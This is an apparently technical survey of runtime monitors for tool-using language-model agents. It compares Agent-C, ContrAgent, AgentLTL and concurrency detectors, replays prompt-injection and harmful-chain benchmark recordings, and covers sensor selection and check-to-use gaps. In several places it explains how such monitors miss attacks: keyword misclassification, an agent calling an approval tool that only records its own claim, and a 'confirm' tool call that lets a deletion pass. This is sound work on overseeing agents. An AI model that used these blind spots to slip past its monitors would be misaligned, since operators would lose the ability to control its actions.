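Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completions by about the same proportion. At θ = 0.3, stopping prevents 28% of the unsafe runs and 18% of the completions, so the predictions contain some information, but not much. Warnings work better, preventing 65% of the unsafe runs and 20% of the completions.

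In a driving simulator, whose controller is not a language model, the monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was below one second in three scenarios. The longest reported warning time was 38.66 seconds, at θ = 0.7, but it is not evidence that the monitor predicted the violation, because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

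Each model came from only 30 runs. Wang and Wei calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Even that guarantee would assume that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to the future. If the risk also depends on how long ago the agent last checked the stove, and no fact records this, more runs will not correct the estimate.

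### How far can an operator rely on the number?

A probability, unlike a plain ?, lets an operator weigh the burden of a precaution against the loss it might prevent. If a delete without a backup is 50 times as bad as having to make a fresh backup, the fresh backup is worthwhile whenever the risk of such a delete exceeds 2%.

An imprecise probability can still lead to the right decision. With an hourly expiry rate of 1%, the risk at hour 50 is 23%, and with 4% it is 65%. Both risks are far above 2%, so the operator should make a fresh backup either way. But if the operator requires a risk above 50% before interrupting the agent, the decision depends on an expiry rate that may be little more than a guess.

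Collecting more logs may not improve the guess. In the version without a disk reading, b never affects the log, so every expiry rate makes the log equally likely. Someone has to inspect the storage directly at a sample of times to estimate the rate. Mansour (2007) considers the related problem of tracking a hidden state with a slightly wrong model. Errors can accumulate, and the monitor can limit them better when each observation reveals more about the state.

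A mistake in the model's structure can be worse than a wrong rate. On Railway, where a wipe also removes the backups, this model would give a 0% risk for the first 24 hours when the true risk is 100%.

Models learned from an agent's behaviour can also go out of date. ProbGuard's transition probabilities describe the agent and its environment together, so a new language model, prompt or tool can change them. Wang and Wei collect their runs before deployment and don't update the learned model during monitoring. The monitor's warnings can also cause errors, because an agent that has just read one may behave differently from the unmonitored agent in the recorded runs.

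*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses deterministic logical checks on tool-call traces rather than risk estimates of this kind. An operator can use both if the monitor keeps the logical verdict separate from the risk estimate. For a delete at hour 80, the retention bounds alone still give the verdict false. For a delete at hour 50, the monitor can output the verdict ? with the 41% risk and the expiry rate used to calculate it, so the operator can recalculate the risk if the provider changes its retention policy.

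## What do the recorded traces of language-model agents allow a monitor to decide?

Several research groups have built temporal monitors for language-model agents. Most give logical verdicts instead of risk estimates like ProbGuard's, so what they can decide depends on what each entry in the agent's log contains.

Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) and ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) check an agent's tool calls before they run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes another such monitor, which can also score finished runs and use the scores to train a model. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that share a memory and can spoil each other's work by reading or writing the memory at the wrong time.

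| Monitor | Logic | What each event records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | first-order logic on finite traces | tool, arguments, output, and selected values of the tool state just before the call |
| ContrAgent | LTL on finite traces | tool, arguments, result, user and model text, permissions, running totals |
| AgentLTL | first-order LTL on finite traces | tool, arguments, result, position in the run |
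| concurrency detectors | conditions on histories, written in the specification language TLA+ | values read and written, times of reading and writing, available tools |

First-order logics have variables for data, so a rule can require that the agent open only orders belonging to the customer who logged in.

### Blocking a call before it runs

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C rejects it and has the language model generate another. AgentLTL blocks calls on the same condition. A rule can trigger blocking if it has at least one bad prefix, which is a weaker requirement than being a safety property. Rules with no bad prefixes, such as "the agent eventually closes every file it opens", can be checked only when the run ends.

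After each event, ContrAgent computes what the rest of the run must still satisfy, and reports a violation when this requirement simplifies to "false". It may report a violation later than the first bad prefix. The check took 0.16 milliseconds per call in one test.

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. If the assumption fails permanently, the contract no longer binds the agent. ContrAgent's assumptions concern only what the monitor can read, such as whether a tool returned a valid authorisation, whereas the assumptions about backups in earlier sections described hidden state.

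A monitor can block an agent's calls, such as a delete, because they pass through it. Changes that the environment makes on its own, such as a backup expiring, don't pass through the monitor, so it can't stop them.

### What the guarantees cover

Kamath and colleagues prove that whenever a run under Agent-C ends normally, its trace satisfies the rules. The trace includes values read from the tool state, so the guarantee also covers that state if, as they assume for simplicity, only the agent's calls change it; otherwise, the guarantee covers only the trace.

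Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of the retail tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C it always followed them, as the theorem predicts. Rejecting calls did not stop the agent from finishing its work, as the share of tasks completed within the rules rose slightly, from 77% to 80% in retail and from 42% to 44% for the airline.

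Some of the rules require the customer to confirm an action before the agent takes it. To make these rules checkable, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, whose only effect is to record an approval in the trace. But the language model decides when to call the tool, so the entry shows only that the agent reported an approval, which is weaker evidence than the customer's own words.

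ContrAgent's guarantees also apply to the log. For τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 policy rules that a monitor can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that depend on facts in the database. They assume that the agent's software reports events faithfully, so the guarantees do not cover lost entries.

A run can leave the database exactly as the customer wanted and still violate a log property. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the τ²-bench tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed none of them in all four without breaking a rule. Most of these violations were minor. In 97–99% of the successful runs, the agent sent the user text and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. With that rule excluded, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts without a violation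 was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

ContrAgent's live test used SOPBench, where written procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent did not carry out from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedures in the agent's prompt raised the share for forbidden tasks to 94%, but completion of permitted tasks fell to 64%.

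Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on twelve kinds of procedure and seven language models. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the model immediately repeated it, raised average compliance for five models and lowered it for two. The largest gain was from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a small model with a reward based mainly on the compliance score. On procedures it had not seen in training, its compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers from 8% to 46%. The tools in these tests only did arithmetic and always gave the same output for the same input, so there was no hidden state that could change.

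Another of their experiments shows that whether an answer passes a check on the log can be a poor guide to whether it is correct. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects, and checked whether every name and number in the answer appeared in some tool's output. With the default prompt, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers passed the check. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, passed in 52% of its runs, but more than 90% of those answers were wrong. A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to check.

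### Agents that share a memory

In one of Khan's examples, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June from shared memory. While it spends several seconds drafting a flight booking, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the wrong day. Khan calls this stale generation. A detector can find it if the log contains the values and times of all reads and writes. Other detectors check for a planned tool that disappears before the agent uses it, writes that take effect in the wrong order, and a "causal cascade", in which an operation remains in effect even though it relied on another that the system later cancelled.

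Khan used the program verifier Verus to prove that each detector reports exactly the histories that match its specification. These proofs make up 24 of the project's 274 proof obligations. For the causal cascade, however, the specification describes a substitute for the real anomaly. Deciding whether the real anomaly occurred requires knowing whether the system cancelled an operation and which earlier operations each one relied on, and a plain log has no fields for either. The substitute instead flags any operation that read a value no surviving operation had written, which causes false alarms for values that were in memory from the start.

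The substitute can miss a real cascade, although Khan presents it as catching every one. Suppose operations 1 and 2 both write "approved" to the same place, and operation 3 reads it. The system then cancels operation 2 and drops it from the log. Operation 3 relied on operation 2, so this is a cascade. But the log now looks as if operation 2 never existed and operation 3 relied on operation 1, so the substitute does not flag the cascade.

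The detectors' guarantees cover the recorded history of the shared memory. Emails and payments take effect outside that memory, and cancelling an operation does not undo them. A correct report of stale generation may also make no difference to the agent's decision. Khan measured how often a fresh value would have changed the decision, and the frequency ranged from never to always, depending on the agent's role.

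### Five rules replayed on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested what temporal monitoring can achieve with recordings that researchers already use. This study is separate from the drone-swarm experiments described earlier. They replayed recorded runs, rather than running agents, through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, which extends LTL with data variables and time limits.

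The recordings came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether text in an agent's inputs can divert it from the user's task. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

All five rules have the form G(r → O a), which means that whenever a risky call r runs, an approval a has come earlier. Apart from the names, this is the log property G(d → O k) from the backup example. Each rule covers one kind of risky call:

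- destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it
- switching off a protection
- making a payment or other financial commitment
- sending or sharing data
- operating a device or changing a configuration.

The software classifies calls by keywords in the tool's name. A call counts as destructive if the name contains "delete" and as an approval if it contains "confirm".

| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
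|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, agent running on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

On STAC, MonPoly, a formally verified version of MonPoly, an independent monitor and the researchers' own program all flagged 347 chains, so an error in the monitoring software is unlikely to explain the result. R-Judge's figure is low because the harm in most of its unsafe records lies in what a text says, which these rules do not examine.

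In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 18% it fired at that call, so a monitor that blocked calls would often have had time to act. But a flag is weak evidence of an attack. At these rates, if one run in a hundred were a successful attack, only about 2.4% of flagged runs would be attacks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules suit choosing runs for human review but not blocking calls.

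### Why the history made no difference

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the proposition a is false at every step and G(r → O a) reduces to G¬r, which forbids every risky call. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts without temporal logic.

This also explains why detections and false alarms rise together. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where both attackers and ordinary users want to move money, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs. In its travel tasks, where few calls send money or data, they flagged 17% and 11%.

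G(r → O a) is monitorable here because it is a safety property and the monitor can observe both of its propositions. Except where the keywords misclassify a tool, the 36 alarms on harmless runs are correct verdicts, because a risky call ran and the log contains no earlier approval. They are false alarms only if the monitor is meant to detect calls the user didn't want, which is what the operator cares about.

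ContrAgent did better on AgentDojo because it had more information. Xiao and colleagues found that, across recordings from 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. They used each task's reference solution, which comes with the benchmark, to decide which recipients and other targets were legitimate. An operator of a real agent has no such solution and would need to get that information elsewhere.

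### Checking payees against earlier account data

Kekatos and colleagues also tried a history-dependent rule that flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear as a sender or recipient in account data from earlier in the run. Suppose an agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The rule allows the transfer if the payee is a supplier in the transaction list, but flags it if the account number appears only in the body of an email, even though the final call looks equally ordinary in both cases.

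They wrote a similar rule for emails, which flags a recipient who does not appear in an earlier directory or calendar entry.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any payment (banking) | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| payment to a payee not in earlier account data | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| any sending or sharing of data (workspace) | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| email to a recipient not in earlier directory data | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

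The payee rule removes almost half the false alarms and keeps most of the detections. The samples of harmless runs are small, but the pattern also holds in recordings from other models. Across all of them, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 workspace runs. Neither rule could have added false alarms, because each fires only where the broader rule does.

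The benefit shrinks when all five kinds of rule are used together, since another rule may flag the same harmless run. For banking and workspace combined, the two refinements reduced the share of harmless runs with at least one flag from 40.8% to 32.4%, while detection fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%.

The refinement works because the proposition "this payee appears in earlier account data" is true in some runs and false in others, whereas "approved" is always false in AgentDojo. The new proposition still only approximates "the user wants to pay this payee", because the agent paid someone new in six harmless runs, and a known payee may be the wrong one. Outsiders can also write part of a trace, so a rule that relies on such content needs evidence of where it came from.

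### What the recordings leave out

Kekatos and colleagues then counted how many runs in each benchmark contain the information that a rule about history would need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| user confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| identity of the recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| identity of the object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
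| time of each event | none | none | none |
| structured state of the environment | none | none | none |
| whether an action is reversible | none | none | none |

Better extraction would not recover the approvals missing from AgentDojo, because each of its 6,899 runs has only one user message, which sets the task. The agent then works alone, so the user cannot answer a proposal, even in the 4.6% of runs with a "user confirmation".

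STAC's users speak more often, an average of 2.6 times per run. Searching their messages instead of the tool names raised the number of chains with possible approvals from 6 to as many as 70. But an approval came before the harmful step, where it could have affected whether the chain broke the rule, in only 3 of the 483 chains.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes any data. Users send about seven messages per run. None of τ-bench's 26 tools has a name that suggests an approval, so the keyword method would again have found nothing. But they found explicit permission before a change in the users' messages in 1,039 runs (52.5%). Each of these messages followed an agent turn with no tool call, which suggests that the user was replying to a proposal.

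About 89% of the τ-bench runs change data, so roughly four in ten of those had no permission that the search could recognise. Some agents may have skipped the confirmation, and some users may have given it in words the search missed. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the five rules would detect when approvals are present. But it shows that agent logs can contain approvals, and that AgentDojo and STAC lack them because of how those benchmarks work.

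Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| when and in which session | `timestamp`, `session_id` |
| who did what | `actor`, `tool`, `action` |
| to what or whom | `object`, `recipient` |
| where information came from and how far to trust it | `source`, `trust_domain` |
| permission | `approval_id` |
| state of the environment | `state_before`, `state_after` |

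The three benchmarks already supply the tool and the action, and some runs identify the object and the recipient. None of the benchmarks supplies a timestamp, an approval identifier, a session identifier, the two state fields or the trust domain. Kekatos and colleagues expect recording the new fields at each call to add little overhead, but they warn that an approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a turn to approve anything. Similarly, a benchmark can fill the two state fields only if its tools can report the relevant state.

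The recorded traces had no timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. One rule allows an agent to export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one made 48 hours after. These tests confirm that the logic can express the rule and that the software applies it correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents would break it.

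### Observed, inferable and hidden propositions

The theory of hidden state suggests sorting these policies by the kinds of propositions they contain. A proposition is observed if the log contains its value, inferable if the log and a stated assumption together determine its value, and hidden if runs with different values can produce the same log. The same proposition can belong to different groups in different benchmarks.

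| Proposition | Used in | Status |
|---|---|---|
| a tool with a risky name ran | all five rules | observed |
| the payee appears in earlier account data | payee rule | observed |
| the user has paid this payee before | purpose of the payee rule | inferable if the account data is correct and complete |
| the user approved the agent's proposal | all five rules | AgentDojo: inferable, and always false; τ-bench: often inferable from the user's reply |
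| consent is less than 24 hours old | time-limit rule | hidden in all three attack benchmarks, which record only the order of events |
| the action is irreversible | purpose of the rule on destructive calls | hidden |
| the user wants this particular call | purpose of most of the rules | hidden unless the user's messages settle it |

The monitors check propositions near the top of the table, but operators usually care about those near the bottom. For instance, the monitors use the keyword "delete" as a proxy for "irreversible", yet Railway recovered PocketOS's data after a delete call.

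A complete log fixes the values of r and a, but not the hidden facts they stand for. This gap is easy to overlook because rules such as r → O a depend only on the current step and earlier ones. With a complete log, they are therefore true or false at every step, never "unknown".

A call to Agent-C's approval tool, `action_confirmed`, can appear in the log even when the customer did not approve. Suppose an agent calls the tool and then cancels an order. In one run, the customer agreed to the cancellation. In another, the language model misread the customer's answer as agreement and made the same two calls. If the log contains only tool calls, the two logs are identical, as in the backup example, and "every cancellation follows an approval" is true in both. The customer's messages could distinguish the runs, just as the users' messages in τ-bench revealed approvals that the tool names did not.

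An error that Kekatos and colleagues found and corrected in their own software is a more extreme case. Their list of approval keywords included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches "slack". The software therefore counted 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals, and every later risky call in those runs passed the rules. Together with a smaller keyword error, this reduced the overall detection rate on AgentDojo to 61.6%. The formula was still true or false at every step of these logs, even though nobody had approved anything.

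Even with the correct keywords, a rule can miss an attack. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then calls `delete`. Every chain in STAC is an attack, but this one satisfies the rule on destructive calls because a tool with "confirm" in its name ran first.

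## Which extra observations would make a property monitorable?

Recording more about each tool call can turn a hidden proposition into an observed one. Every addition adds some overhead, so an engineer needs to know which ones a particular property requires. These additions change only the interface to a system. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool interfaces for agents, points out that two interfaces to the same backend can make different distinctions visible.

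### A procedure for checking a property

An engineer can combine the methods from earlier sections into one procedure:

1. Write the property about the world, even if it mentions facts that the log doesn't contain. In the backup example, this means starting from G(d → b) and not from G(d → O k).
2. Mark each proposition as observed, inferable or hidden.
3. Write down the assumption about which runs the system and its environment can produce. This may make some hidden propositions inferable.
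4. Build the product of the observation automaton and the two knowledge monitors, and search it for ugly observations.
5. If the result isn't good enough, add an observation and repeat from step 2.

If every backup lasts between 24 and 72 hours, G(d → b) has no ugly observations, but the monitor can still miss a delete at hour 50 if the backup has already expired.

Step 4 therefore needs another search, for violations that the monitor can't detect. The engineer treats a delete without a backup as a fault and looks for a faulty run and a fault-free run with the same log. In the backup example, the search finds two runs with a backup at hour 0 and a delete at hour 50. The backup expires at hour 49 in one run and at hour 60 in the other. A useful extra observation has to differ between the two runs, so either a log entry for the expiry or a reading of the storage at hour 50 would work.

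Running this search once with every available observation switched on saves work. If the monitor still can't detect a violation, it won't detect it with fewer observations either, because removing observations never makes a verdict more specific. This shortcut doesn't work for ugly observations, since an extra observation can create one, as in the earlier example with the hidden flag.

### Choosing the smallest set of sensors

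In the theory of discrete-event systems, choosing what to observe is called sensor selection. Cassez and Tripakis (2008), in *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, define the problem as follows. Let Σ be the set of events for which a sensor is available, and let Σₒ be the subset that the engineer chooses to observe. The fault has no sensor. A diagnoser reads the sequence of observed events and outputs 0 or 1. It is a (Σₒ, k)-diagnoser if it outputs

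- 0 on every run without a fault, and
- 1 on every run that has continued for at least k steps after a fault.

The system is Σₒ-diagnosable if such a diagnoser exists for some k. Unobserved events do not appear in the sequence, as in a plain list of tool calls. The task is to find a smallest set of observed events, Σₒ, that makes the system diagnosable.

One example is small enough to solve by hand. The system has sensors for two events, a and b. In the faulty run, the fault comes first, followed by a and then b. The two normal runs are one with only a and one with only b. After these events, nothing observable happens in any run.

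| Sensors | Log of the faulty run | Logs of the normal runs | Can the observer detect the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | empty | empty; empty | no |
| a | a | a; empty | no |
| b | b | empty; b | no |
| a and b | a, b | a; b | yes, after two steps |

The smallest set therefore contains both events. But a single sensor that responds to either event without distinguishing them would also be enough, because it gives two signals in the faulty run and one in each normal run. Cassez and Tripakis call this kind of observation a mask.

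Which extra observations are needed can also depend on how long the operator is willing to wait. Suppose the faulty run continues with another a. The sensor for a is then enough by itself, because only the faulty run contains two a's, but it detects the fault after three steps instead of two.

Checking whether a given set of sensors works takes time quadratic in the size of the system, but n sensors give 2ⁿ possible sets. Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* that deciding whether there is a working set of a given size is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

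Cassez and Tripakis give a shorter proof that starts from the clique problem. A clique is a group of points in a network in which every two points are linked, and deciding whether a network has a clique of a given size is NP-complete. The proof turns each point into an event. For every two points a and b that are not linked, it adds a run that consists of the fault, then a, then b. The only normal run produces no events that the observer can see. The observer can therefore detect the fault only by seeing a or b, so at least one of them needs a sensor. This means that the points whose events have no sensors must all be linked to one another, forming a clique. The engineer can leave out n sensors exactly when the network has a clique of n points.

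This hardness matters little when the list of candidate log fields is short. An engineer can check all 1,024 subsets of ten fields, but forty fields have about a trillion subsets.

A faster method is to start with every sensor and remove them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would make the system undiagnosable. This needs only one check per sensor, but the result may not be a smallest set. Suppose each faulty run contains a followed by one of b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the normal run contains none of these events. The sensor for a alone is enough, but if the engineer removes it first, the other three must all stay.

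Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, use "optimal" in this weaker sense, to describe a sensor set that can't be made any coarser. *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006) reports that a related control problem, choosing sensors that supply enough information to steer the system, probably can't even be approximated well in polynomial time.

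### Sensors that switch on and off

Sensor selection means choosing the sensors once, before the run starts. *Sensor selection for detecting deviations from a planned itinerary* (2021) contrasts it with sensor activation, in which the observer switches sensors on and off during the run. Cassez and Tripakis call such an observer "dynamic".

Suppose the faulty run contains the fault, then a, then b, while the normal run contains b and then a. A fixed set of sensors must detect both events, because either one alone gives the same log for both runs. A dynamic observer watches only for a at first, and once a occurs, it switches to watching only for b. It then sees b only in the faulty run, because in the normal run b happened while its sensor was off.

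*Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) defines an observer's cost as the worst-case average number of active sensors over a long run. Here this average falls from 2 to 1.

A dynamic observer is a deterministic automaton in which each state has a set of events to watch. Events outside that set don't change the automaton's state. Checking whether a given finite observer works takes polynomial time, as it does for a fixed set of sensors.

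Cassez and Tripakis use a game to find an observer. Player 1 chooses which events to watch, and chooses again after each observed event. Player 2 chooses what the system does, and tries to build two runs with the same observations, one fault-free and the other at least k steps past a fault. An observer works if it prevents Player 2 from completing such a pair. The algorithm collects all the working observers in a single automaton and can then select the one that uses the fewest resources. This takes time exponential in the size of the system and in k, and doubly exponential in the number of events.

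A clock can further reduce the number of events an observer has to watch for. In an example from *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010), the observer first watches for a. If a occurs within 2 time units, the observer then needs to watch only for b. Otherwise, it needs to watch only for c. Without a clock, it would have to watch for both b and c.

The backup monitor can use its clock in the same way. Under the retention assumption, it can infer b when the newest backup is less than 24 or more than 72 hours old. It needs a reading of the storage only for deletes that occur when the newest backup's age is between those limits. Cimatti and colleagues' monitors can use such occasional readings because they accept different observations at different steps.

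### Three additions to the backup example

Suppose again that the only backup call comes at hour 0, that every backup lasts between 24 and 72 hours, that only logged calls make backups, and that a delete leaves existing backups alone. An engineer could add one of three observations:

- **Expiry entries:** the log records when the last remaining backup expires.
- **A read-back:** just before each delete, the monitor asks the storage whether a restorable backup exists.
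- **A snapshot:** the log records the state of the storage with each call, at the moment the call returns.

The table gives the verdict on a single delete, provided that the observations fit the assumption.

| Addition | Delete at hour 10 | Delete at hour 50 | Delete at hour 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | ? | false |
| expiry entries | true | false if an expiry entry has appeared, otherwise true | false |
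| read-back | true | false if it finds no backup, otherwise ? | false |
| snapshot | true | true if it shows a backup, otherwise false | false |

All three improve the verdict at hour 50. At hours 10 and 80, they instead test the assumption. If a read-back finds no backup at hour 10, or finds one at hour 80, the verdict becomes × (out-of-model). Without the read-back, the monitor would have given a definite verdict based on a false assumption. An operator who reads the storage only between hours 24 and 72 saves some calls but gives up this test.

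With expiry entries, the monitor clears the delete at hour 50 because the log contains no such entry, so the log must be complete. If an expiry entry were lost, the monitor would clear a delete that violated the property. An expiry entry must have appeared by hour 80, so if there is none, the monitor outputs ×. The log should also record every other way backups disappear, such as a wipe on Railway.

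A snapshot taken as the delete returns records the value of b at the moment the property refers to, so the monitor no longer needs the retention assumption to judge that delete. If a wipe at hour 10 removes the backup along with the data, a monitor that relies only on the snapshot correctly outputs false.

The snapshot has to be taken at the time of the delete and include the storage that holds the backups. The records in *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for building training data for tool-using agents, contain the environment's state only before and after a whole run, which doesn't determine b at a delete partway through. In a resettable test environment where only the agent's calls change the state, an engineer could find b by replaying the calls from the initial state. This may not work on a live database, because other programs also change it. *Planarian* (2026), on managing the state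 of an agent's environment, stresses that this state is both local and remote and has to stay consistent. A snapshot of the agent's own machine would not contain the provider's backups.

### The gap between reading and deleting

A read-back describes the storage slightly before the delete. If it finds no backup, and none appears before the delete returns, then b is false at the delete and the property has failed. The monitor can check the second condition in the log because, under the assumption, only a logged call could make a backup.

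When the read-back finds a backup, the delete is safe only if the backup can't disappear before the delete returns. At hour 50, the backup could expire before then, so the verdict stays inconclusive (?). The delete itself could also destroy the backup if the assumption about deletes is wrong.

A reading just after the delete has the opposite strength. A backup found then must already have existed at the delete, unless someone made it in between. A missing backup may have expired only after the delete returned. Taking both readings leaves a single undecided case, provided that no backup appears between them:

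| Reading before the delete | Reading after the delete | Verdict on the delete |
|---|---|---|
| no backup | no backup | false |
| backup | backup | true |
| backup | no backup | ? |

Security researchers call this gap between a check and the action that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if what it read could not have changed.

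Lilienthal and Hong then combined pairs of calls into a single tool, so that the language model no longer had to run between the two. In one environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. They describe the combined calls as atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between them, but 0.07 seconds is still enough time for another program to act. The combined calls are atomic only if the storage also prevents other changes while the tool runs.

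Even the longer gap may be acceptable for ordinary expiries. If a backup has a 2% chance of expiring in each hour, spread evenly over the hour, the chance that it expires within 1.70 seconds of a correct reading is about 1 in 100,000. Without any reading, the risk at hour 50 was 41%. The 1 in 100,000 estimate does not apply to an attacker, who can choose when to make the change.

Finding these gaps automatically is still hard. Lilienthal and Hong asked GPT-4o to identify risky pairs of calls from the tool descriptions. The resulting detector found 25% of the vulnerable tasks when given the benchmark's reference sequences of calls, and 14% when given the sequences the agent planned. An engineer should therefore mark the pairs by hand, using the property as a guide.

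Transactions could also let a monitor check for a backup while a delete is still provisional. In *Atomix* (2026), a tool runs when the agent calls it, but its effects become permanent only when the runtime allows the transaction to settle. This requires a tool that can hold back its effects. The provider's retention job could still remove the backup before the delete settles, so the provider would also have to protect the backup until then.

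### Out-of-date and incomplete readings

A reading can describe a moment earlier than the request. Many storage services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, so a request may reach a copy that is out of date. That copy may lack a backup the agent has just made, or still list one that has expired. The gap then starts at the moment the copy describes, and the monitor must allow for changes since then.

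A tool call can succeed even though its response never arrives, and an agent that simply tries again may then perform the action twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that checks the external state after an ambiguous response to find out whether the call took effect. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the software repeats the call only if the check returns false.

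The tests used two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. In a separate test, an agent that checked the state but never repeated a call completed about 80% of its tasks, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for an agent that repeated calls without checking. The samples are small, but they suggest that checking the state provides most of the benefit.

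A reading must also test the right condition. Mansoor and colleagues warn that checking whether a record exists won't reveal that it is only partly complete. A listed backup may be damaged, so the entry alone does not prove that b is true. A reading can also indicate that b is false when it is true, as the dashboard did in the PocketOS incident. Only a test restore shows directly that a backup is restorable, but running one before every delete could take much longer than a simple reading.

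### Overhead, delay and privacy

Expiry entries increase with the number of backups that expire, read-backs with the number of deletes, and snapshots with the number of calls. In a session of 1,000 calls with five deletes, read-backs add five requests, while snapshots add 1,000 records. An engineer can shrink the records by storing only the value of b, or take snapshots only at deletes. Expiry entries need the provider's cooperation, and someone has to write the check behind each read-back, which Mansoor and colleagues did by hand for each task.

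Delay matters most to a monitor that blocks calls. A read-back slows the delete but lets the monitor stop it if there is no backup. A snapshot after the delete gives a more accurate verdict but comes too late to prevent the loss. If expiry entries arrive promptly, the monitor can block without an extra request. A practical compromise is to read the storage before the delete, block the call if there is no backup, and take a snapshot afterwards for the record.

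Adding an observation never makes a diagnosable system undiagnosable, but it can break opacity by revealing a secret event. If the monitor must detect that same event, no set of observations can make the system both diagnosable and opaque to the same observer.

If the event to detect and the event to hide are different, some choice of observations may reveal the first without the second. Suppose a hospital wants to detect deletes without a backup but hide which patient records its staff have opened. A full snapshot of the database might include the access history, but a yes-or-no reading of b usually would not. Even that reading could reveal the secret if, for example, opening a certain record always suspended the backups. Yin and Lafortune's *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems* describes a method for choosing when to activate sensors, and the method covers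 both bounded-delay diagnosability and opacity.

The hospital could also let only the monitor read the private state, and publish only the monitor's verdicts. Those verdicts are then observations, so the hospital has to check opacity for everyone who receives them as well.

### What a sound claim must state

A definite verdict is correct only relative to the conditions under which the monitor reached it. A sound claim must therefore state the property, the observations, the assumption and the guarantee that log entries arrive. The table gives these parts for three verdicts in the backup example, all for the property that a restorable backup exists when the delete returns.

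| Verdict | Observations | Assumption | Guarantee about log entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| the delete at hour 10 was safe | backup and delete calls, with times | a backup lasts at least 24 hours and survives the delete | both entries are genuine and their times are correct |
| the delete at hour 50 was safe | the same calls and expiry entries | backups disappear only by expiring | also, no expiry entry before the delete is missing |
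| the delete at hour 50 was a violation | the same calls and a read-back that found no backup | only logged calls make backups, and the reading was current and correct | no entry for a backup call between the reading and the delete is missing |

Even verdicts on the same delete depend on different conditions. The violation verdict at hour 50 remains correct if the provider changes its retention policy, because it doesn't depend on how long backups last. The safe verdict at hour 10 depends on that policy, but losing other log entries can't make it wrong.

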